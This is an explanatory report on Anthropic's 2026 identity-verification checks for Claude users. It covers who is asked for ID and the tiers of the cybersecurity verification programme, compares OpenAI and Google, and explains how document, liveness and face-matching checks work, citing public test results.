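# Government ID checks for Claude users: how they work, what they collect and what they can prevent

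## What Anthropic introduced in April 2026

In mid-April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced identity verification for Claude in its online help centre. Anthropic asks some account holders to prove who they are with a physical government photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. Another US company, Persona Identities (Persona), collects the documents and pictures on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic has said that the check affects only a small number of users, but has not published a figure.

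Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded in 2021, builds large language models, programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, draft documents and write computer code. It calls itself "an AI safety and research company" in its privacy policy, versions of which ConductAtlas has compared. Claude is the name of both its models and the app most people use to access them. The app had tens of millions of monthly users by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026).

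Anthropic offers consumer and commercial accounts. The consumer plans, Claude Free, Pro and Max, are meant for personal use. The commercial services are Claude Team, Claude Enterprise and the developer platform, which programmers use to build Claude into their own products. These services fall under separate business terms. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy in June 2026 to cover ID data, but its *Summary of changes to our Privacy Policy* (2026) limits those changes to the consumer plans.

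### Identity verification, age assurance and "know your customer"

Identity verification means confirming that a government ID is genuine and belongs to the account holder. Whoever runs the check can then link the account to a legal name.

Unlike identity verification, age assurance establishes only that a person is above an age limit, and it can do so without anyone learning who the person is. Claude also has an age check, which reports sometimes confuse with identity verification. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, a help page dated 18 May 2026, covers people whom the company's systems flag as possibly under 18, the minimum age for the consumer product. Anthropic disables the account and emails the user a link to Yoti, a different outside company. The user can take a selfie from which Yoti's software estimates an age, photograph an ID, or share an "over 18" confirmation from Yoti's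 own app. Yoti deletes the images as soon as it has checked the age, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. In identity verification, Persona holds the ID and the selfie, and Anthropic can open the record on Persona's platform when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

Identity verification is only the first step in what banks call "know your customer". Laws against money laundering require a bank to establish who a customer is, find out who is behind a customer that is a company, check names against sanctions lists, and keep watching the account for unusual payments. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the technology research firm Forrester says that banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies have long required strong proof of identity for high-risk, high-value transactions, and that Anthropic's move implies it now puts some uses of generative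 AI in that class.

The comparison with banks works well for the document check itself but less well for the rest. Banks are generally required by statute to identify their customers, while Anthropic chooses which users to check. Anthropic gives "legal obligations" as one of its reasons, but on the help page it names no law that requires the check.

### The April help page

Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026) records the page's date as 13 April 2026, though some accounts put the announcement a day later. Anthropic opened with the sentence "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it." It then said the check was meant to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies (the rules on what people may do with Claude) and comply with legal obligations.

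Anthropic said on its page *Identity verification on Claude* that it was introducing the check "for a few use cases". Users might see a prompt when opening certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic did not specify which capabilities or explain what a platform integrity check involves.

The user needs an original, physical photo ID issued by a government, legible and undamaged. Anthropic accepts passports, driver's licences, state or provincial identity cards, and national identity cards from most countries. It refuses photocopies, screenshots, scans and photographs of a photograph. It also refuses student cards, employee badges, library cards, bank cards, temporary paper IDs and digital IDs, including the driver's licences that some governments now issue to a phone.

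The user also needs a phone or computer with a camera, because Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Anthropic wrote "may", but some outlets, including The Next Web, reported that anyone submitting documents would also have to supply a selfie photo or video. Anthropic expected the procedure to take less than five minutes. If the photo is blurred or the system cannot read the document, the user gets several attempts and can then contact Anthropic through a form.

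Anthropic said it chose Persona for the strength of its technology, its privacy controls and its security safeguards. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* noted that Persona also provided age checks for OpenAI's ChatGPT and software that estimates ages from faces for the games platform Roblox. Anthropic promised on the same help page not to train its models on the identity data or pass it to anyone for marketing.

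### A check for some users

Anthropic never announced a general ID requirement, though many readers thought it had. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* began with the claim that Claude's users would soon need government ID "in order to use the service". The next sentence narrowed this to certain capabilities, but people tend to repeat the first version. More than six months after the launch, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that the company was still not applying the check to every user.

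Anthropic tried to correct the impression within days. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), published on 17 April, reported that a company spokesperson had told Business Insider the check applied to "a small number of cases" in which Anthropic saw activity that pointed to possible fraud or abuse. This is narrower than the help page, under which routine checks could in principle reach people who aren't suspected of anything.

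"A small number" is also hard to quantify. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic had not said what percentage of users would meet the check. With a user base in the tens of millions, even a rare check can build up a substantial store of documents. If one in a thousand of 20 million users met it, 20,000 people would be handing over a passport or a licence.

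### The first reactions

The early response from users was mostly hostile. TechRadar reported that some users worried the company would store their data and use it for other purposes, despite its promises. Biometric Update wrote that users did not seem happy about giving identity data to Persona in particular. The two accounts agree, but they are reporters' impressions and not based on a survey.

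The timing contributed a good deal to users' objections. Claude had gained many users early in 2026, while Anthropic was in an open dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons, during which the US government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. People who had come to Claude because Anthropic seemed to be standing up to state surveillance now learned that it might ask for their passport and a picture of their face. Anthropic's choice of Persona as its supplier made the objections stronger. Earlier in the year, the chat platform Discord had dropped a plan to use Persona after its users objected, in part because Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the surveillance-software company Palantir, has a stake in Persona through his fund.

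The announcement came during a wider American debate about showing ID online. ID Tech Wire discussed it alongside Wisconsin Governor Tony Evers's decision that month to veto a state age-verification bill on privacy grounds, and a warning from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, about how much sensitive identity data a few vendors were accumulating.

Forrester's analysts were more welcoming. They expected better verification to make operations more secure and reduce attacks on Anthropic's models, and they thought that people planning to use Claude for hacking would hesitate if they had to give their names. They also thought employers might one day rely on a check Anthropic had already made instead of repeating it for their own staff. They counted easier and more accurate tracking of what each user does as another benefit. Such tracking is a security gain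 for Anthropic, but it is also very close to what the critics feared.

Even Forrester's analysts expected Anthropic to have trouble defending its privacy promises and the fairness of its appeals, and to lose some customers over the inconvenience. They saw no need for strong proof of identity when someone asks a chatbot to summarize a sports team's tactics. They also noted that people who object can switch to a competitor that doesn't ask for ID, or run a freely downloadable model on their own computer. Those options are also open to would-be abusers, which limits how much one company's check can achieve. The analysts' expectations were forecasts, since Forrester had no results from the check.

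### From April to November

The main events of 2026, in order:

- 13 April: Anthropic publishes the help page on identity verification.
- 18 May: Anthropic's separate help page on age assurance through Yoti carries this date.
- 8 June: Anthropic publishes a new privacy policy that covers ID and face data.
- 17 June: Anthropic revises the help page on identity verification.
- 8 July: The new privacy policy takes effect.
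- By late August: Anthropic has added business verification to the help page.
- 1 October: Users in Russia begin to report bans.
- Late October: Russian passport holders living abroad report bans straight after a check.
- 12 November: An updated usage policy takes effect.

The June changes were mainly to the legal text, but much of the second round of news coverage read as if the ID requirement were new. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* called the policy the most substantive revision since September 2025. The policy introduced a category called Verification Data, which covers ID images, details from the document, face images, the result of the check, and the face template, a set of numbers computed from a picture of a face so that software can compare it with another. The previous policy, from January, stayed in force until 8 July, so Anthropic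 ran the checks for about twelve weeks before a policy with a dedicated category for this data applied.

Diffchecker's comparison of the help page's April and 21 June versions shows only one substantive change, in the paragraph on appeals, where Anthropic now told banned users to log in before filling out the form. The company's public explanation changed more. Its spokesperson Michael Aciman said in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) that the requirement concerned a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal. Some commentators connected the timing with a US export order that had shut down Anthropic's strongest models earlier in June, but the company denied any link.

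By late August, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* included business verification, which extended the check to organisations. Someone acting for an organisation has to supply its legal name, address and registration number, as well as their own photo ID and perhaps a selfie. This is closer to what banks do, although the page does not list ownership details among the requirements. Anthropic also tightened the rules for everyone in that version. The ID must not have expired, and the camera has to be on a phone, whereas a computer's webcam was previously enough. This version was still online in early November.

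Most of the autumn's news came from Russia, which is not one of the supported regions (the countries and territories where Anthropic officially offers Claude). The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reported account bans there. Four weeks later, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from Russian citizens in places where Claude is available, such as New Zealand. Anthropic had not commented, and nobody had independently confirmed that nationality was the cause of the bans.

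Russian media and Telegram channels reported on 11 November that Anthropic would start blocking employees of Russian companies the next day, wherever they lived. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) showed that the rule dated from the previous year and that the list of supported regions matched the one from May. The usage policy, which the ID checks exist partly to enforce, did change on 12 November. Anthropic gathered its rules against networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section, specified that nobody may use Claude to build guidance and control software for weapons, and reworded its rules on surveillance. It also prohibited sustained and needless cruelty towards its AI models.

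## Which users are asked, and what sets off a check

In late August, Anthropic still listed the three triggers from its April announcement: certain capabilities, routine platform integrity checks, and other safety and compliance measures. It has since partly explained the first, but not the other two.

### The three triggers

Users know about a capability check in advance. By the autumn, Anthropic had documented one capability that requires ID: security work that Claude normally blocks, such as testing whether an attacker could exploit a software flaw. People who want to do this work with Claude apply to a programme and show ID as part of the application. They know why Anthropic wants the document, and they can withdraw.

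Cybersecurity is probably not the only such case. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, a guide for administrators, mentions "several verification programs", some of which give access to models that the company may not offer to everyone. Applicants have to sign in to a Verification Portal to see which programmes are open to them. Anthropic also uses the word "verification" for other kinds of checks. *Expanding support for scientists* describes a Team plan for researchers with its own verification form, but the stated condition is that the applicant must lead a research group, or hold an equivalent post, at an academic or nonprofit institution.

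Anthropic has never defined a "platform integrity check". Technology companies generally use "integrity" for their work against fake accounts, spam and organised abuse, which would match the spokesperson's remark in April about possible fraud. The word "routine" is less clear. It could mean that Anthropic samples accounts at random, checks everyone who does a particular thing, or regularly searches for accounts that already look suspicious. Anyone could face a random check, but an ordinary subscriber would hardly ever face one aimed at suspicious accounts.

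The "other safety and compliance measures" are a catch-all that probably includes location checks. In April, Anthropic listed opening an account from an unsupported location among its reasons for banning people. The Information described the ID policy as the latest of several steps, over about a year, to keep people in countries such as China, Russia and North Korea from using Anthropic's most advanced AI. It also reported that a co-founder of a Beijing startup lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shortly after the company announced the policy. He did not know whether the two were connected, and losing access is different from being asked for ID, so his case is weak evidence about who gets asked.

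Anthropic was no more specific in the privacy policy that took effect in July, where it wrote that it may ask people to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances". Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* pointed out that the company did not explain those circumstances, beyond saying that it wants to keep its services safe and secure. The two checks are also easy to confuse because Anthropic put age and identity in the same sentence.

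There is a reasonable case for some of this vagueness. If Anthropic announced that three accounts on one payment card would set off a check, people running networks of accounts would open two per card. That is a reason to keep exact signals and thresholds secret, but a much weaker reason not to name the capabilities that require ID. An abuser gains little from knowing which ones they are, and Anthropic now names the cybersecurity ones.

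### Plans covered and plans exempt

The July privacy policy covers only the consumer plans and, as Techzine reported, leaves out business subscriptions. However, commercial customers can still be asked to show ID.

Anthropic invites applications to its cybersecurity programme from Pro, Max, Team, Enterprise and developer accounts, and from Ultra, a newer plan for individuals, according to *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page that was online in early December. It excludes only the Free plan. An owner or administrator, who must have a physical photo ID ready, applies once for the whole organisation. On a commercial plan, one person's passport may therefore cover an entire security team, whereas a researcher with a Pro account shows a passport for that account alone.

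It is less clear whether a Team or Enterprise user could get an unrequested prompt during an integrity check. Anthropic's help page does not limit the three triggers to any plan. The company's statements to the press were about individual users and a change to the consumer policy, so they do not settle the question either.

### "Flagged but not banned"

Anthropic's best-known explanation of who gets asked came in June, after a user on X said they would stop using Claude because of the company's ties with Persona. Thariq Shihipar, whom Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* describes as a software engineer at Anthropic, replied that the update affected few people. The Miami Herald traced the "flagged but not banned" explanation to one of his posts. The Next Web, which credited TechCrunch with breaking the story, called Shihipar the spokesperson, apparently by mistake.

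The June explanation only partly fits the help page. A flagged account could well come up in an integrity check or a compliance measure. But Anthropic also asks for ID from security researchers who apply for wider access, and they have done nothing to be flagged for. By October at the latest, the June explanation was too narrow to cover everyone who had to verify.

Shihipar's account may have been accurate at the time. In the spring, people applied to the cybersecurity programme through a web form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, in which the company offered to adjust its safeguards for users whose legitimate work Claude was blocking. Anthropic did not mention ID in its introduction to the form. If the checks in June were limited to suspicious accounts, Shihipar and Aciman were describing what Anthropic was doing then, while the help page and the policy set out everything it reserved the right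 to do. The help page is therefore a better guide to whether a user could be asked for ID next year.

The word "appeal" fits less well, because people ordinarily appeal a decision they have been told about. Here Anthropic starts the process, and a user may not know about the flag until the prompt appears. On its help page, the company discusses appeals only for banned users, who fill out a form, and it does not present an ID as a way to contest a flag. The Next Web's paraphrase, that users could verify themselves instead of losing access entirely, describes the arrangement better. This is better than an immediate ban for someone wrongly suspected, but keeping the account may depend on handing over the ID.

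An ID check can also resolve only some suspicions. It can help if Anthropic doubts that an account belongs to a real person, or thinks that one person is running twenty accounts. If the flag came from what the user typed, a passport shows who typed it but not what they intended. Anthropic has not said which kind of flag leads to a check. It also has not published the share of users who pass, which matters for judging the June explanation. The check mainly clears people if nine in ten flagged users verify and carry on, but if most lose their accounts anyway, calling it "a route of appeal" overstates what it offers them.

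Shihipar also denied, on the company's behalf, that the ID check was linked to the June export order. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside and outside the US, from using Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models, and some people suspected that the check was a way to restore American citizens' access. Gizmodo gave two good reasons to doubt this. Anthropic had announced the check in April, before the order, and most US states issue driver's licences that do not record citizenship, including to foreigners living there on a visa. Anthropic accepts a driver's licence, so the check it described could not reliably have told citizens from other residents.

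### What happens to users who decline

Anthropic's privacy policy presents verification as a choice. In the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic says that it may ask for verification, then introduces the list of data with "If you choose to do so". Techzine described the same policy as a request for documents "in exchange for access". Both descriptions can be true, since a user can be free to refuse and still lose access by refusing.

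How much users lose by not completing a check appears to depend on the reason for it. In the cybersecurity programme, the loss is fairly mild. If Anthropic turns down an applicant, they keep the generally available models and can apply again after seven days. Someone who abandons the application at the ID step should be in much the same position, with Claude's ordinary safeguards still in place.

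Anthropic explains on its help page how to retry a failed check, but it has published no rule for what happens when a user closes a prompt they did not ask for. The account might stop working, lose some functions or keep working with the flag in place. Anthropic gives no deadline for complying and does not mention refunds, which matter to subscribers who have already paid for the month or the year. If the June explanation is right, refusing means giving up the chance to clear the flag, and a ban may follow. That is an inference from what the company told reporters, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

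OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* covers access to extra products, features and models, and says that people who are not approved can keep using whatever they already had. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* covers ordinary eligibility checks, in which the company "occasionally" asks users for more information, such as a copy of a government ID. It says that OpenAI cannot make exceptions, but it does not say what happens to users who refuse.

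### Showing ID to do security work

The Cyber Verification Program is the clearest link between a user's identity and the capabilities they can use. Much of a defender's work looks the same as an attacker's. To fix a flaw with confidence, a security engineer may need to write the code that exploits it. Anthropic therefore runs automated filters, called classifiers, that interrupt some of this work for ordinary users. Anyone can still ask Claude to review code for mistakes or patch a known problem. Members of the programme get looser filters and access to the Claude Mythos models, which Anthropic counts among its most capable.

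Until the autumn the programme had one level of access. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic announced three:

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | The applicant only, or no default limit for an organisation | Two days |
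| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews were running late in early December |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual applicant, such as a bug bounty researcher, needs the same ID and phone as for any other check, and must also describe the work and accept the programme's terms. Anthropic doesn't list a professional certificate or published research as a condition at this level, so it relies heavily on the ID check. The company aims to answer within two days.

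At the higher tiers, a passport is easier to provide than the other evidence required. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access must offer independent proof that it does security testing, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in a public database for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if its business registration is at least a year old, it publishes information about its services, at least two of its testers hold certificates in offensive security, and it can produce a recent client reference, contract or test report. The organisation must also vouch that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use.

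Anthropic tells applicants to make sure that the name on this evidence matches the person or organisation it is verifying. A certificate or track record is worth little if anyone can use it, and the ID ties it to the applicant. The ID alone shows only that the applicant exists and can be found again if something goes wrong.

Some safeguards still apply after approval. At every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which knock a system offline by flooding it with traffic. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its restrictions on biology also still apply to verified security researchers.

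### Business verification

The cybersecurity programme is also the best clue to what business verification is for, because Anthropic asks organisations applying to it for the same company details and representative's ID that the general help page lists. Anthropic says a check can fail if the registration number is incorrect, which suggests that a person or software compares the number with an official record.

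In its cyber programme, Anthropic uses "business" to cover nonprofits, universities and government teams as well as firms. Applicants choose between the business and individual routes, and Anthropic warns them to choose carefully because the choice affects what they can get. Organisations that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services must also link their cloud account to an Anthropic account. For Google and Microsoft, this involves running commands that Anthropic supplies. Anthropic uses the link to confirm that the applicant administers the cloud account, which a passport can't show.

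Anthropic may turn an organisation away if it cannot confirm who the organisation is and what it does, according to an October version of the programme page. It also considers the applicant's legal environment and the chance that the applicant will pass the tools on or that somebody could force it to hand over access. The company is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Legal names and registration numbers help Anthropic look into these questions but do not answer them, because a properly registered company with an honest director can still be in a country whose government might demand the use of its account.

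Businesses other than security firms could also be asked to verify. Anthropic's general help page lists the same three triggers for businesses as for individuals, so a company could in principle get a request without having applied for anything. Anthropic has given no example of this happening.

### OpenAI's and Google's checks

OpenAI began linking ID to its stronger models a year before Anthropic's announcement. Singh's *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (2025) reported that the company had described a "Verified Organisation" status for developers who wanted to use certain future models through its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Verification required a government ID from a supported country. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reported that each ID could verify only one organisation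 in 90 days. OpenAI attributed the requirement to "a small minority of developers" who deliberately broke its usage policies. It had already worked with Persona on sanctions screening.

By late 2026 OpenAI had widened the scheme. It may now require identity verification, business verification or both for access to certain products, features, models or programmes, and it requires business verification for advertising. Its document rules are close to Anthropic's, although it also accepts residence permits and work authorisation cards. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, a rule that does not appear on Anthropic's help page, and warns that repeated attempts may lead to blocked access. This limit makes it harder for one person to open many accounts. Anthropic may apply a similar limit internally, but it has not told users so.

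OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's programme for security work is Daybreak, which has two levels. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work, but only approved businesses can get Daybreak Red, which is for advanced testing. Blue reduces refusals on some models, but customers need Red to get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model. Anthropic is more generous to individuals here, since even its lowest tier includes Mythos.

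OpenAI is stricter about the account itself. Before starting the identity check, an individual needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves at sign-in that its owner is present. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply. The security key addresses a weakness of every ID check, which is that someone other than the person who verified the account may use it later. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant sign-in methods for Defense Access.

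OpenAI's identity check for individuals runs through Persona, like Anthropic's. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that the check combines a government ID with "know your customer" checks and other signals, such as the condition of the user's device. OpenAI told some individual Blue members that it had found a technical fault in its verification. It removed their access and asked them to apply again, without promising to restore it. OpenAI apologised for the error but did not say how many people it affected.

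Google, by contrast, runs background checks on organisations that apply to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* for advanced cybersecurity models, looking at their security history and record of ethical conduct. Organisations apply through the account team that manages their Google cloud contract. Google describes no way for an individual researcher to apply with a passport. It expects each member organisation to restrict the tools to its own security staff and track who uses them, so employers are largely responsible for knowing who the individual users are. Four Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, reported in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the programme had more than 650 participating partners when it opened on 2 September 2026. Anthropic has not given a comparable figure for its own checks.

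Google may still check some individuals. In *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*, a post on the company's developer forum, a hackathon participant complained that requests to Google's Gemini models were failing while an identity check was in progress. However, the error message was about used-up credit, and the participant was asking whether the identity check was the cause. The post is some evidence that Google checks certain developers' identities, but hardly any evidence that it blocks developers who haven't finished the check.

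### Whether Anthropic was first

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic rolls out government ID live selfie KYC verification for Claude users* called the April announcement "a first for major consumer AI chatbots". Other accounts didn't limit the claim to consumer chatbots, and that broader claim is wrong because OpenAI had announced government ID checks for developers a year earlier.

It is plausible but unproven that Anthropic was the first to ask users of a general chatbot for government ID. OpenAI's 2025 ID scheme was for organisations that built software on its models, and people who only chatted with ChatGPT did not need it. The Information reported in April 2026 that OpenAI barred customers in the same adversary countries as Anthropic but did not require ID verification. However, by July 2026 OpenAI had a short notice online about occasionally asking users for a government ID. If OpenAI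 was already doing this before April, Anthropic was at most the first to publish a detailed procedure with a live selfie for users of a general chatbot.

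## How the document and the selfie are checked

Once a user accepts the prompt, Persona's software runs the check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reports that users had to choose the region that issued their document, supply a photo of it and complete a face scan. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides systems of this kind into three parts. One tests whether the document is genuine, another (the liveness check) tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, and the face comparison tests whether that person is the one pictured on the document.

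Anthropic has documented what users must supply and the usual reasons checks fail. Persona has documented the checks it sells, but each client chooses which of them to require and how strict to make them. Anthropic has not published its choices, so Persona's manuals show only which checks a Claude user may face. Other vendors' manuals and public tests are better evidence of how such checks usually work and how often they go wrong.

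### Choosing the country and photographing the document

The software needs the document's issuing country because layouts and security features vary so much between countries. Persona's *Government ID Verification* handles documents from more than 200 countries and territories, and each client decides which countries and types of ID to accept. Anthropic does not list the countries whose IDs it accepts.

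A user may mistakenly select the country they live in instead of the one that issued the document, or they may hold a valid document from a country that the client excludes. Persona's developer guide, *Verification Checks*, lists the second case under fraud, so a failed "fraud" check does not always mean that the user tried to deceive anyone.

Next, the user photographs the document. Persona's *Fraud Best Practices for KYC Verifications* advises clients to ask for both sides of the card and to require photos taken on the spot, because an uploaded file is easier to edit or reuse. The software then makes a standardised copy of the picture for the later steps.

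Many honest users probably fail at this point. Persona's *Why is my ID being rejected?* lists a blurred or badly lit picture as the most common cause that a user can fix. Glare or a missing corner can also spoil the photo. Anthropic tells users that a new photo in better light or a different ID fixes most failures. The University of Michigan, another Persona client, warns in *Succeeding with Persona ID Verification* that a webcam may not capture the ID or the selfie clearly. That may be why Anthropic had stopped accepting webcams by late August.

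Users don't always learn what went wrong. Persona explains in *I see a "Couldn't verify photos" screen* that it keeps one of its retry screens vague on purpose, because fraudsters could also use a precise message to learn what to correct.

### Testing the document and reading its data

The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), an industry standard, defines a fake document as either a counterfeit, made by somebody other than the issuing authority, or a genuine document that somebody has altered. It calls the presence of the original physical document "document liveness". Anthropic wants the original to be present, so it refuses photocopies, scans and screenshots. The details on a scan may all be correct, but a scan doesn't show that the user has the document.

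Software can test a document partly by reading its data and looking for contradictions. Persona's *Understanding Government ID Verification results* lists what the company's software extracts from an American driver's licence: the name, birth date, address, identification numbers, and dates of issue and expiry. Many licences repeat the printed details in a barcode on the back, and Persona offers a check that the two agree. For passports, Entrust's *Document report*, a manual from another vendor, describes comparing the printed text with the machine-readable lines on the photo page.

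Persona's example licence had to pass ten checks. It passed six, three did not apply, and the one it failed was enough to fail the document. Persona separates signs of fraud from poor picture quality, so a client can distinguish a user with a blurred photo from one whose ID data are inconsistent.

A client can also compare the ID with details it already holds, such as the user's name. Anthropic has not said whether it does this, and it does not list a mismatched name among the reasons a check can fail. If it does compare names, someone who signed up under a nickname or former surname could fail with a genuine passport.

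The document test is the weakest part of the procedure, judging by the US Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of public tests. DHS gave seven document-checking systems genuine IDs from Maryland and California, along with fakes obtained through its investigators' laboratory. It expected a high-performing system to accept fewer than 10% of the fakes and reject fewer than 10% of the genuine IDs. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine IDs. One system rejected more than 97% of the genuine IDs and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

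The best system did far better. Its maker, Microblink, reports that it accepted 0.88% of the fakes and rejected 3.15% of the genuine IDs. DHS kept the vendors anonymous, so its results don't show how Persona would have done. The test also covered IDs from only two American states, a narrow sample for a check that accepts passports and identity cards from most of the world.

### The liveness check

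A genuine passport is limited proof of identity if the selfie could be a picture of somebody else's face, so the liveness check is meant to rule that out. Persona's *Selfie Verification* takes three pictures by default, with the user facing forward, left and right. Persona says its software evaluates signals such as motion, depth and timing. A client can choose to require only a single forward-facing picture, which is easier for the user but protects less against fraud.

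The on-screen instructions suggest why honest users fail the selfie check. Persona may ask them to move closer, turn their head slowly, take off their glasses or find a place without other people in view. Bad lighting is also a problem.

Active liveness checks ask the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while passive ones analyse pictures the camera has already taken. Persona's three poses resemble an active check, though its software may well use both approaches. Testers measure how often either type of check rejects a live person and how often it accepts an attack.

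DHS tested six active and twelve passive systems in the 2025 rally. Eight of the passive systems met its minimum standard for letting live people through, but only one met the minimum for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, from Paravision, rejected fewer than 0.5% of live people and accepted 1.7% of attacks. Three of the active systems met the minimum for stopping attacks. One of them stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of live people. Another, from Idemia, rejected 4.8% of live people, accepted 3.3% of attacks and took 23 seconds on average.

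Howard and colleagues looked more closely at honest users. They recruited 634 paid volunteers in September 2024, photographed them with three models of phone, and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set these systems to reject about 1% of live people. The researchers then counted how many systems stayed below 3% on every phone:

| Conditions | Systems below 3% | Predicted rejection rate for a typical system |
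|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Good lighting, with the volunteer using an automatic camera app alone | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

Claude users take their own pictures without help, so the second row is closest to their situation, though the third may be closer for anyone doing the check in a dim room. The phone mattered almost as much as the vendor. One system made practically no errors in office lighting. In low light, it rejected 66% of volunteers photographed with an iPhone 14 but only 4% of those photographed with a Samsung Galaxy S22.

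If a system rejects too many honest people in poor light, its owner may loosen the settings, and it will then catch fewer attacks even in good light. Howard and colleagues raised this danger but did not measure it, since their experiment contained no attacks. An earlier NIST evaluation of passive systems, which they cite, did not examine lighting or automatic capture.

Active systems can make more errors with older users. In an earlier DHS demonstration with 660 people, they made errors for 9% of those aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Passive systems worked more consistently. In 2025, DHS again found higher error rates among older users for some active systems, as Paravision noted in announcing its own results. An older Claude user may therefore have more trouble than a younger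 one with a check that asks them to turn their head for the camera.

The effect of AI-generated faces is less well documented, and Biometric Update's accounts of the DHS tests give no separate rate for them. The DHS figures are for presentation attacks, in which somebody shows the camera a false face, such as a printed picture or a mask. In the earlier demonstration, the median system accepted 2% of attacks with screens and printouts, but one system accepted 88%. Generated images can also be used in an injection attack, in which somebody feeds the system false images in place of a real camera view. A system that stops every printout could still miss some injection attacks.

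Persona claims in *Selfie liveness detection* that it protects against both kinds of attack. For presentation attacks, it says the testing laboratory iBeta found that its system complies with an international standard. For injection attacks, it makes the weaker claim that its approach "aligns with" a European standard. It gives no error rate for either.

### Comparing the two faces

For the last test, the software finds the face in the document photo and in the selfie, and computes a face template for each. *Face Matching & Thresholds*, an engineering reference, describes a common design in which each template is a list of 512 numbers. The numbers don't correspond to simple measurements such as the width of a nose. Engineers train a neural network to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person, even if the lighting or hairstyle has changed.

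The software then works out how similar the two lists, a and b, are:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, it multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same place in the other and adds up the results. To get |a|, it squares the numbers in list a, adds them up and takes the square root, and it does the same for |b|. A result near 1 means the lists follow almost the same pattern, while a result near 0 means they have little in common. Other vendors may use different formulas. Persona shows its clients a risk level for the comparison, such as "minimal" in the example in *Understanding Selfie Verification results*.

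Someone has to choose a threshold for the similarity score, and the software reports a match if the score reaches it. Two rates measure its errors. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that it rejects.

An invented example shows why lowering one of these rates can raise the other. Suppose the software compares five people with their own ID photos and gets scores of 0.45, 0.62, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.88. It also compares five impostors with other people's ID photos and gets 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.48. At a threshold of 0.40, all five genuine users pass, but so does the impostor who scored 0.48. The false non-match rate is 0% and the false match rate is 20%. If the client raises the threshold to 0.50, that impostor fails, but so does the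 genuine user who scored 0.45. The false match rate falls to 0% and the false non-match rate rises to 20%.

No threshold classifies all ten people correctly, because one impostor scored higher than one genuine user. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Better software or clearer photographs can reduce both by separating the two groups' scores.

Persona's *Configuring Selfie Verification checks* asks clients whether they would rather avoid passing people who should fail or failing people who should pass. Anthropic has not said which it chose. Even a clear choice can be hard to carry out. When DHS asked vendors to aim for a particular false match rate, most had trouble setting a threshold that achieved it, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

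### How well face comparison works

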